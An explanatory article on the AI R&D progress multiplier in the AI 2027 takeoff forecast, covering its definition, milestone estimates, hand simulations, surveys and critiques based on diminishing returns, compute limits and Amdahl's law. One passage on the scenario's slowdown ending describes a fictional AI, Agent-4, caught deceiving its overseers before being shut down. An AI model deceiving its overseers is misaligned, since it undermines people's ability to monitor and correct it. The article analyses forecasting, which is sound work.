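# The AI R&amp;D progress multiplier in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast

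## What the multiplier measures and how the April 2025 forecast used it

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much faster AI software improves when AI systems help with the research and development (R&D) than when humans do it alone. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would make in five weeks without it. The measure comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, month by month as its AI systems take over more and more of its research until, by the end of 2027, they outperform humans at every cognitive task. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote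 the text to make it more engaging.

*Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement by two of the five, Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives the reasoning behind the last and fastest stretch of the story. It defines "takeoff" as the time between an AI that can do all of a company's coding and an AI with wildly superhuman abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask whether AI could get from the first to the second within months or a few years by improving its own software, with no growth in the computing power ("compute") used for training. They concentrate on software because a better algorithm can go into the next AI almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. They split the parameters between them for lack of time, and describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially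 on intuitive judgement.

### The definition

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress and one that is barred from doing so. Algorithmic progress means getting better at turning a fixed amount of compute into capable AI. Neither version can scale up its compute by more than a token amount (they suggest 1%). The multiplier is the number of weeks the second company would need to make as much algorithmic progress as the first makes in one week.

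The company "without AI" may still use AI in a "static role", which includes using existing models to generate synthetic training data, distilling a large model into a smaller one, and running experiments on models. It may not use AI to improve the training process, to think up and rank research ideas, or to write and run the experiments. Banning the static uses would have made the no-AI company implausibly slow, because human researchers need models to work with and to study. The multiplier is supposed to capture AI doing the kind of work that researchers do.

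The definition must also specify the no-AI company's staff and compute. If a company whose AIs do nearly all the research fired half its researchers, its actual progress would hardly change. But without AI, the remaining half would progress much more slowly than the full staff, so the multiplier would jump even though the AI was the same. Adding chips would also raise the multiplier, because AIs make better use of large amounts of compute than humans do. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore give the no-AI company the staff and compute that OpenBrain would have had if past growth had continued, ignoring automation. They use this baseline for every company and call it the "least bad solution" they have found. The drawback is that the multiplier compares a company's progress with what a projected workforce would achieve without AI, not what its current workforce would, and nobody can observe the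 projected workforce.

The multiplier counts the time researchers spend waiting for experiments as well as the time they spend thinking and coding. It measures speed relative to ordinary human research, so progress can soon stall even when the multiplier is high. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives the example of a field in which ordinary human research halves the cost of training a certain class of model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would at first halve every 3.65 days. But if humans would have run into diminishing returns and hard limits after 5 to 10 years, the AIs would run into the same limits after about 18 to 37 days.

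The definition is hard to apply at very high values, because AIs might eventually make discoveries that would take unaided humans an infinite number of weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they aren't sure how to handle this, but they suggest reading an enormous multiplier as a loose average over areas where the ratio is large but finite and areas where it has no finite value.

### Labour uplift, algorithmic progress and overall progress

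The multiplier is broader than labour uplift and narrower than overall progress, though it is easily mistaken for either. Labour uplift is how much more productive AI makes the staff. Overall progress is the growth of AI capability from all sources, including the extra compute that companies buy each year.

Take a laboratory where a typical project lasts ten weeks: five weeks of thinking and coding, and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. AI arrives and makes the staff ten times as productive, a labour uplift of 10x. The five weeks of work shrink to half a week, but the five weeks of waiting remain, so the project now takes five and a half weeks. Algorithmic progress has sped up by 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8x. Even infinitely productive staff could not push this laboratory past 2x so long as it ran the same experiments in the same way. (It could do better by choosing more informative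 experiments, which is why the multiplier is only normally smaller than the labour uplift.)

The step from algorithmic to overall progress depends on how much of AI's improvement comes from software. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, attributes about half of all AI scaling since 2020 to algorithms, and the forecast uses the same split, with compute supplying the other half. If AI speeds up the software half and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then

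overall speedup = ½ × multiplier + ½

The laboratory's 1.8x becomes 1.4x. What began as staff ten times as productive has ended as AI progress 40% faster than usual.

The forecast's own figures shrink in the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI able to do all the coding would speed up the code-writing part of research by about 100x. They put the resulting multiplier at 5, which the formula converts to 3x overall. Kokotajlo and colleagues drop the extra half for large multipliers, where it hardly matters, and equate a 4x multiplier with roughly 2x overall and a 10x multiplier with about 5x.

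### The four milestones

The forecast marks out takeoff with four levels of ability.

A superhuman coder (SC) can do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers. Speed here means how quickly the SC finishes tasks, so one that thinks only ten times as fast as a human but wastes less effort could still qualify. The definition doesn't cover choosing which experiments to run.

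A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) keeps the same speed and numbers but does much higher-quality work. It exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this gap as a ratio, so if the best researcher's labour is worth three times the median researcher's, an SIAR's labour is worth 3 × 3 = 9 times the best researcher's.

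The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) applies a similar standard to every cognitive task, and compares the AI with the best and the median professional in the whole field rather than in a single company.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates a multiplier for each milestone, based on surveys of researchers and the authors' own judgement. For each gap between milestones, it also estimates the human-only time, which is how long humans without AI help would need to reach the next milestone. This estimate assumes that the number of researchers and the hardware stay fixed, and that no training run uses more compute than the one that produced the superhuman coder (SC).

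| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone (80% interval) | Forecast date, median (80% interval) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5x | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25x | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250x | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
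| ASI | 2,000x | none | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

Every date in the table assumes an SC in March 2027, as in the scenario. The team expected it slightly later. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and that other team members had later medians. They kept 2027 because changing the story would have been annoying and because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year.

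### The simulation by hand

The simulation converts human-only years into calendar years. If the multiplier stayed at 5 from SC to SAR, four human-only years would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 calendar years. But AI improves as the research advances, so the simulation raises the multiplier from 5 to 25 over that period.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that they interpolate "exponentially". One natural reading is that each equal share of the remaining research multiplies the speed by the same factor. Halfway through the work from SC to SAR, for instance, the multiplier is the geometric mean of 5 and 25, about 11. Adding up the calendar time that each small slice of work takes gives a formula for a multiplier that rises from a to b:

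calendar time = human-only time × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

For the three gaps this comes to

- SC to SAR: 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 = 0.40 years
- SAR to SIAR: 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10 = 0.30 years
- SIAR to ASI: 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) ÷ ln 8 = 0.16 years

The published medians are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. (If the multiplier rose exponentially with calendar time instead, the last two figures would be 0.19 and 0.11, so the reading used here is probably the right one.)

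The small mismatch in the SC-to-SAR gap comes from the 15% chance that the gap is zero, because the first AI to master coding might already be a full researcher. Including these zero-length cases lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, and the median calendar time to 0.34 years. It also gives a 90th percentile of about 0.96 years, compared with the published 0.95.

The forecast's upper value for SAR to SIAR is 380 human-only years, which should take about 6 calendar years. That agrees with the 2034 date in the table above, but elsewhere Kokotajlo and Lifland give the upper end of this gap as 56 years, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point.

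Each gap is about five times as long as the one before it in human-only time, but no longer in calendar time, because the average speed at which AI crosses it rises even faster, from roughly 10x to 64x to 590x. The median gaps add up to 118 years of human research, and in the hand calculation, AI completes this in ten months. At a constant 5x, it would take nearly 24 years. The forecast of a takeoff in about a year therefore depends heavily on the multiplier continuing to climb after coding is automated, which is the part that had the least evidence in 2025. The level of the multipliers also matters, since halving all four would exactly double all three calendar times.

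The simulation does not explore that possibility. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, so every run uses 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. The very wide intervals in the table come only from uncertainty about the human-only times. The simulation also leaves out growth in training and experiment compute, which would make takeoff faster. The median date for ASI is April 2028, some months later than the date reached by adding the three median gaps to March 2027, because the distributions have long tails on the slow side.

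Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR, with a range of 0 to 2.1 years, which puts the SAR in October 2027 instead of July. Three of them estimated the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming the SAR arrived in 2027. Their median was 1 year, about three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, with a range of 0.1 to 2.1 years.

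The FutureSearch forecasters thought the research from SAR to SIAR was easier, putting its human-only time at 11.5 years, compared with 19 in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. They expected the work to take one calendar year, which implies an average multiplier of about 12, while the takeoff forecast's figures imply about 64. Dividing one median by another is crude, and there were only three forecasters, but the comparison suggests that they expected a longer calendar time because they thought AI would speed up the work less.

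### The multiplier in the scenario

The scenario has its own series of multipliers, scattered through the text, which did not come directly from the simulation. Lifland told Daniel Filan in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026) that the takeoff forecast informed the spacing of the story's milestones but was otherwise mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. They finished the forecast late, and moving the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting.

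| Date in the scenario | AI system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | latest Agent-1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, the SC | 4x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10x |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's AIs | 25x |
| August 2027 | AIs of its Chinese rival, DeepCent | 10x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, the SAR | 50x |

Only the first of these dates, early 2026, had passed by December 2026. The multiplier in the story doubles once between early 2026 and January 2027, and about every seven weeks from March to September 2027.

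The scenario's values are close to the forecast's but not identical. Its multiplier for the SC is 4x, compared with 5x in the forecast. The scenario reaches 25x, the forecast's value for an SAR, in August, which is the scenario's official date for that milestone. However, the text doesn't introduce Agent-4 as the superhuman researcher until September, when the multiplier is 50x.

AI 2027 also predicts that algorithmic progress will speed up much less than the increase in AI labour. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. In September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Progress is then no more than about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI,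 because the company lacks the compute to run all the experiments its AIs could use.

After October 2027 the scenario splits into two endings. In the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project uses the multiplier to show how much research speed OpenBrain gives up for safety. OpenBrain catches Agent-4, by then at 70x, deceiving its overseers. It shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with Safer-1, which reasons in English that humans can read but has a multiplier of only 20x. By February 2028 its successor Safer-3 has reached 200x, ahead of DeepCent's 150x. Elsewhere in the scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000x by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they spent little effort on that number because the story would go much the same way if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000x.

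## How the authors arrived at 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x

For 5x, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways very fast coding could help research, guessed how much each would help and multiplied the guesses. For 25x, they relied mostly on small surveys of AI researchers. They then extrapolated to 250x and 2,000x from one of the survey answers.

### 5x for the superhuman coder

The superhuman coder (SC) takes over implementing experiments, which means coding, running and monitoring them. Humans still do most of the selection, which includes thinking of ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. Even if coding were about 100 times as fast, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

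Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their estimate of 5x by asking how a company could use its chips better if coding took almost no time or effort. They think the biggest gain would come from flexible prioritisation. Suppose a company's most important team gets 20% of the compute. Giving it 100% today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder (SC), the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, so the team could go about five times as fast.

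| Effect of nearly free coding | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation: moving compute to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments: redesigning projects to need less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste: catching bugs beforehand, stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments: testing more variables at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity: copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

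The geometric midpoints of these ranges multiply to 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland also got 5.8x from Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for uncertain quantities, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. That interval follows if the errors in the five guesses are independent, but a worse-than-expected compute shortage could shrink several of the factors together. The five low ends multiply to 1.9x and the five high ends to 18x.

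Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5x, which they call "just a guess". They thought it might be too low because an SC would also help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments. They also thought it might be too high because human thinking time could become the bottleneck sooner than they assumed, and the same method gave an implausible answer for the next milestone.

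### 25x for the superhuman AI researcher

For the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also chooses the experiments, Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods, which gave 417x, 26x and 24x.

The 417x came from another breakdown into factors. The authors started with the SC's multiplier and allowed for better prioritisation, better debugging and smaller experiments (1.5 to 3 each), and for still fancier experiments (1.1 to 1.5). They also expected better research taste, because many more AIs would think about each decision (2 to 8) and each would think better (1.5 to 5). Lack of diversity would offset some of this gain (0.3 to 1). The 90% interval was 130x to 1,900x. They set the result aside because it "feels too high".

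The other two methods use data from four surveys, three of them informal. The fourth is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews from March 2024 about a company where AI has replaced all the staff.

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people in a Twitter poll | How much faster would your research go with 10 times the compute? | Median between 1.2x and 2x |
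| AI safety researchers in a Slack poll (6 data points) | The same question, and how fast would it go with a tenth of the compute? | Medians of 1.18x and 0.6x |
| 8 friends of the authors, current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | How much faster would research go if everyone at your company were as good as the best, compared with everyone being as good as the median? | Median 6.25x, or 3.25x counting research taste alone |
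| 5 current or former employees of leading AI companies | How fast would AI progress be with 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast? | 1.5x to 20x, geometric mean about 5x |

The 26x comes from a series of hypothetical changes to a company. In the first, each employee is replaced by a digital copy that works 30 times as fast. The chips run no faster, so each copy has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of its own working time. The Slack poll suggested that researchers with a tenth of their compute would keep 60% of their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more compute than the respondents' work did. To estimate the speed with a thirtieth of the compute, they used the formula 0.4^(log 30/log 10), which multiplies speed by 0.4 for every tenfold cut in compute. They give the result as 0.22, so the first change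 makes research roughly 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22).

The formula gives 0.26, so the first step should be nearer 8x than 7x. Correcting it raises the final answer from 26x to about 29x, a small change given the 90% interval of 8x to 139x. The choice of 40% matters much more. Using the poll's median of 60% would make the first step 14x and the final answer 52x, while using the lowest reply, 20%, would make them about 3x and 10x. The poll's six data points on reduced compute come from only five replies, because one gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical work. The much larger Twitter poll isn't used in the calculation.

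Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about whether to adjust for the fact that AIs don't sleep. Lifland would have raised the 7x to about 10x. Kokotajlo preferred to keep 7x, partly because round-the-clock work is less valuable than faster thinking.

Three more changes turn the sped-up company into one staffed by SARs:

- Thirty times as many workers: 3x (1.5 to 6). Extra workers can't divide up every task, but they can watch experiments as they run, design them more carefully and pursue theory that needs little compute.
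- Every worker as good as the best: 2.5x (1.25 to 5). This is the square root of the surveyed 6.25x, on the assumption that a real company is already halfway between all-median and all-best.
- Less diversity: about 0.5x (0.25 to 0.95), which they call a wild guess.

Multiplying these gives 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26.

The 24x estimate starts with the five interviews. One researcher told Forethought that three years of progress would take two years in the imagined company, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three. Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5x as the typical answer. They doubled it to convert overall progress into algorithmic progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5 to account for replacing ordinary staff with copies of the best. The result is 25x, and their simulation gave 24x, with a 90% interval of 5x to 112x.

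### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods gave such similar results, and settled on 25x. Both methods include a factor of 2.5x, which they derived from their eight friends' answers. Without it, each method gives about 10x, so the agreement doesn't depend on the shared factor, but an error in that factor would change both results by the same proportion. Before seeing the answers, they had guessed 4x, while the friends' median was 6.25x. Using their own guess, both methods would have given about 20x.

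The two calculations also treat copying inconsistently. The chain roughly halves the multiplier because SARs would be near-identical copies, but the interview calculation doesn't, even though it also replaces a varied staff with copies of the best. The same deduction would reduce the interview result to about 12x. Even without that deduction, leaving out the researcher who said 20x lowers the typical answer to about 3.6x and the multiplier to about 18x. Forethought recruited the five researchers through existing professional contacts and considers them most representative of those who expect fairly fast progress.

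Dropping the 417x matters more than any of this, since a geometric mean of all three methods would be about 64x. Some evidence supports dropping it. The researchers in the Forethought interviews also estimated the gains from bug-free experiments, better design, smaller scale and better prioritisation one at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that these multiply to about 14x on average, nearly three times what the same people said when asked directly. Breaking a speedup into factors seems to inflate the estimate, perhaps because the factors overlap. The 5x for the SC also comes from a breakdown, and if it were inflated as much, the SC's multiplier would be only about 2x. But the SC breakdown has fewer and smaller factors, so it is probably inflated less.

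A separate thought experiment gives an estimate close to 25x. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares a normal AI company with one that has the same total compute but a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than today's median researcher. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and the main author, guesses that the normal company would match the slower company's output in at most a tenth of the time. An automated company with 50 times the normal company's working time, 50 times its staff and only top researchers should then have at least as large a speedup over the normal company, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20x.

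The argument works only if better labour speeds up progress as much as worse labour slows it down. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss reasons this might not hold, such as each extra worker adding less than the last. They try to compensate for that by making the increase in staff ten times as large as the cut. The result is not fully independent support for 25x, because it takes the automated company's size and speed from *AI 2027*, which Lifland also worked on.

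Other forecasters have been sceptical of much smaller speedups. In a pilot study by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, eight AI experts and ten superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the medians as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Tripling overall progress takes a multiplier of about 5, so the question is close to whether AI will soon reach the SC's multiplier. The estimates were low partly because forecasters doubted the dates, but they put the chance of this speedup at only 18% even in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Such an AI could fall well short of an SC, so this doesn't contradict the forecast, but it suggests that they expected weaker gains from automation.

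### 250x and 2,000x

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) differs from the SAR only in quality, by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher. The eight friends estimated that gap at 3.25x for research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this figure instead of 6.25x because engineering would no longer be the main constraint. Applying the gap twice gives 3.25² ≈ 10.6, which they round to 10. Multiplying the SAR's 25x by 10 gives 250x.

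They estimate that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is another 1.25 jumps of that size away. The AI would need three-quarters of a jump to have the same lead over the best human in the whole field as it had over the best in one company, and half a jump to extend its ability to every other cognitive task. Taken literally, this would multiply the SIAR's 250x by 10^1.25 ≈ 18, giving about 4,400x. They expect returns to research effort to fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, so they cut the 18 to 8, which gives 2,000x.

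The step from 25x to 250x squares one survey answer, which magnifies any error in that answer. If the gap in taste were 2x, the SIAR would reach only 100x. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the high pay of top researchers as a sign of a wide gap, but Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) shows why pay is weak evidence. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments at once, and a very good researcher learns something from two of them while a superstar learns from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they find the same two. Since the improvement reaches hundreds of millions of users, the company will pay far more for a slightly better researcher. A tenfold gap in pay can therefore reflect a twofold gap in quality, or less. Despite the thin evidence, the ratio of top to median researchers' value per experiment remained an input in the team's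 revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

This part of the forecast had no direct evidence in 2025, because nobody could survey researchers about colleagues ten times better than the best of them. AI has since begun to outperform people at some research decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This makes research taste above the human level more plausible, but we can't infer from it how much faster research would go, because a model could win 64% of comparisons by a small or large margin.

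The simulation leaves out the large uncertainty about the multipliers. If the SAR multiplier varies across its interval of 8x to 139x and the SIAR multiplier stays ten times higher, the median amount of research needed to get from SAR to SIAR would take from eleven months at the low end to under three weeks at the high end.

### Amdahl's law

A common objection to multipliers this large comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about computer performance. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, the whole process can go at most 1/s times as fast. A task that takes 10% of researchers' time and can't be automated would therefore cap the multiplier at 10. A multiplier of 2,000 would require the share that can't go faster to be below 0.05%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to science in general, with 90% routine work and 10% insights that have to come one after another.

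Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the cap assumes researchers keep running the same experiments. If implementing experiments takes half of the researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that work up, Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to 2x. But if AI chose experiments that were each three times as informative, progress would triple without any experiment finishing sooner.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman (2025) found this too simple. Research also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and better choices in one area don't make up for every delay in another. Newman gave the example of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is hugely better than humans at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no real help with the last ten, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time and cap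 the speedup at 100x.

Greenblatt replied in the discussion under Newman's post that the definition of an SAR rules this case out. An SAR must match the best humans at the whole job while working 30 times as fast. Even if it were no better than a human at the last ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the cap would rise from 100x to 3,000x. The same reply also applies to the chain of insights in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. A faster thinker would finish the chain sooner even when extra thinkers can't help, unless each insight has to wait for an experiment.

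Newman accepted that his objection had depended on a misreading of the milestones, but he still had doubts about how soon AI could become that good at everything. Those doubts bear on the human-only time before the SAR and on the 5x for the SC, whose definition leaves some of the work to humans. Greenblatt thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expected a somewhat slower takeoff. He also argued that a bottleneck objection to the later multipliers has to be about compute, because faster AIs can't make an experiment run faster on the same chips.

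### Why the multiplier might level off

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the multiplier has to level off somewhere, but are very uncertain where. They expect it to pass 1,000x because they see no sign of a limit within the human range. The best researchers at a leading company have about three times the research taste of its median researcher, who in turn probably has at least three times that of the median AI researcher worldwide. They suppose that the range above today's best researchers could be as wide as the range already observed. On a thousand or a million Earths, they speculate, someone would have about ten times the taste of our best researcher, which is roughly the SIAR's level. AI designers could also try architectures and learning algorithms unlike anything in a human brain. They estimate the total room for improvement in choosing experiments at 1,000x or more.

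This is a weak basis for a number, because a three- or tenfold spread among humans doesn't show whether a 1,000-fold spread is possible. The people in the Forethought interviews disagreed even about the next step up. One argued that many humans already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case better choices could help enormously.

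A ceiling on the multiplier would lengthen takeoff substantially only if it were low. In the earlier hand calculation, a ceiling of 1,000x would add about three days to the median step from SIAR to ASI, and a ceiling of 250x would lengthen that step from two months to four and a half. If the multiplier stopped at 25x, because taste could not rise much above that of the best humans, the 19 and 95 years of human-only research after the SAR would take 0.8 and 3.8 calendar years. The whole takeoff would then last about five years instead of ten months.

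## Objections to the forecast and the revised model of December 2025

AI research gets harder as it advances, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. A rising multiplier leads to a fast takeoff only if it outpaces this growing difficulty. Some critics thought that Kokotajlo and Lifland had underestimated how quickly research gets harder, and others thought that AI researchers would run short of chips for their experiments.

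### Diminishing returns

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the balance with a number called r, which is how many times the value of AI research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1, the AIs also become twice as productive each time, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is 2, they become four times as productive, and the next doubling takes half as long. If r is 0.5, they become only 1.4 times as productive, and the next one takes 1.4 times as long. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating pace without more hardware, therefore requires r to be above 1.

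The same reasoning produced the 19 human-only years between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). Kokotajlo and Lifland start from an AI that matches OpenBrain's median researcher. They estimate that the world will have done about 10 years' worth of research by then, counted at the 2025 pace, and that humans would need about 5 more years to reach the SAR. Cumulative research would grow from 10 years to 15, which is a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large by definition, so it needs twice as many doublings:

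15 × 2^(2 × log₂(15/10)) − 15 = 15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

To find r, they assume that going from the median researcher's skill to the SAR's makes research about 5 times as fast. That is 2.3 doublings of speed from 0.58 doublings of research, and r is the ratio of the two, about 4.

The 5-year figure in this calculation is a guess, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, and the result is very sensitive to it. The first two rows below are Kokotajlo and Lifland's own cases. The third applies their formula to r = 1.2, and the last column uses the multipliers of 25x and 250x from the earlier hand calculation.

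| r | Median researcher to SAR, humans only | SAR to SIAR, humans only | SAR to SIAR with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4 | 5 years | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| about 2.3 | 10 years | 60 years | 0.9 years |
| 1.2 | 28 years | about 520 years | about 8 years |

The 1.2 comes from Tom Davidson, whose 2023 economic model of takeoff influenced the AI 2027 team. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, and by April 2025 it had fallen to 1.2. (Davidson measures research labour somewhat differently, so the third row shows how much r matters and isn't Davidson's own forecast.)

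Davidson estimates r mainly from gains in efficiency, such as how much less compute 2025 algorithms need to match an AI from 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this misses new capabilities. They would also estimate how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match an AI from 2025. That figure could be far larger, and for some abilities no amount of compute might be enough. As an analogy, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not play as well as the top engines. Davidson doubles r to allow for new capabilities, but they think the adjustment is too small.

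This is a good reason to think that efficiency data understate r, but we can't infer from it by how much. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that the second comparison is harder to measure, and their value of 4 rests on the guess of 5 years. Davidson's value of 1.2 would still produce an accelerating takeoff, at least at first. But r should fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, and from 1.2 it would only have to fall a little for the acceleration to stop.

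### The compute bottleneck

The calculation of r counts only labour, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If they already have more good ideas than they can test, adding millions of AI researchers might achieve very little.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) take this to its limit in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their main model, algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and on how far algorithms have already advanced. The equation doesn't include labour, so the multiplier would stay at 1 however good the AIs became. If experiment compute stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall towards zero.

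They use the model to forecast AI's time horizon, METR's measure of the longest coding tasks an AI can complete at a given reliability, with length measured by how long the tasks take humans. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so under the model's assumptions, halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they find that AIs would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

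Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption about labour contestable and acknowledge that it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. They tested another part of the model using different sizes of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 language models, and time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they predicted. But the test didn't measure whether better researchers could learn more from the same experiments.

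An appendix adds labour to the model by defining research input as compute^(1−α) × labour^α, where α is the weight on labour. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research input tenfold with no extra chips. But when labour and compute grow at similar rates, this version gives the same forecast as the main model. That makes the dispute hard to settle from past growth, because AI companies have been hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time. The forecasts differ only when labour becomes abundant while chips remain scarce, as would happen in a software-driven takeoff.

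In Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the less extreme argument that r is probably near or below 1 once we account for experiment compute and data. Even if r starts above 1, it would soon fall below, and the explosion would end before software efficiency improved tenfold. Erdil and Barnett also expect most of AI's value to come from its use across the economy, because R&D explains only about 20% of labour productivity growth.

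Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of automation, has a similar emphasis. In GATE, investment drives software research, and better software doesn't directly increase research. By default, GATE also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, while Davidson's model allows a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's cap "far too low".

They agree that experiment compute matters but expect r to stay well above 1, mainly because AIs could choose better experiments, which was also their reply to Amdahl's law. They also point out that AI models have kept getting better for a fixed amount of compute. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the compute used to train a given model stayed fixed, companies were using more and more chips for the experiments behind it. The survey of eight friends is more relevant because its respondents estimated how much faster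 progress would be with better researchers and the same compute.

### Faults in the timelines model

Critics also found faults in the companion timelines forecast, which predicts when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. It assumes that AI speeds up research before then, with the multiplier rising from about 1.1x in 2025. Lifland's median estimate of the SC's multiplier was 8.5x in this model, compared with 5x in the takeoff forecast.

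In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which ran this part of the model backwards in time. The model gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. One of the model's forecasters thought AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster from 2022 to 2024. Titotal calculated that the superhuman coder's multiplier would have to be only 1.17x for the equation to give 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025.

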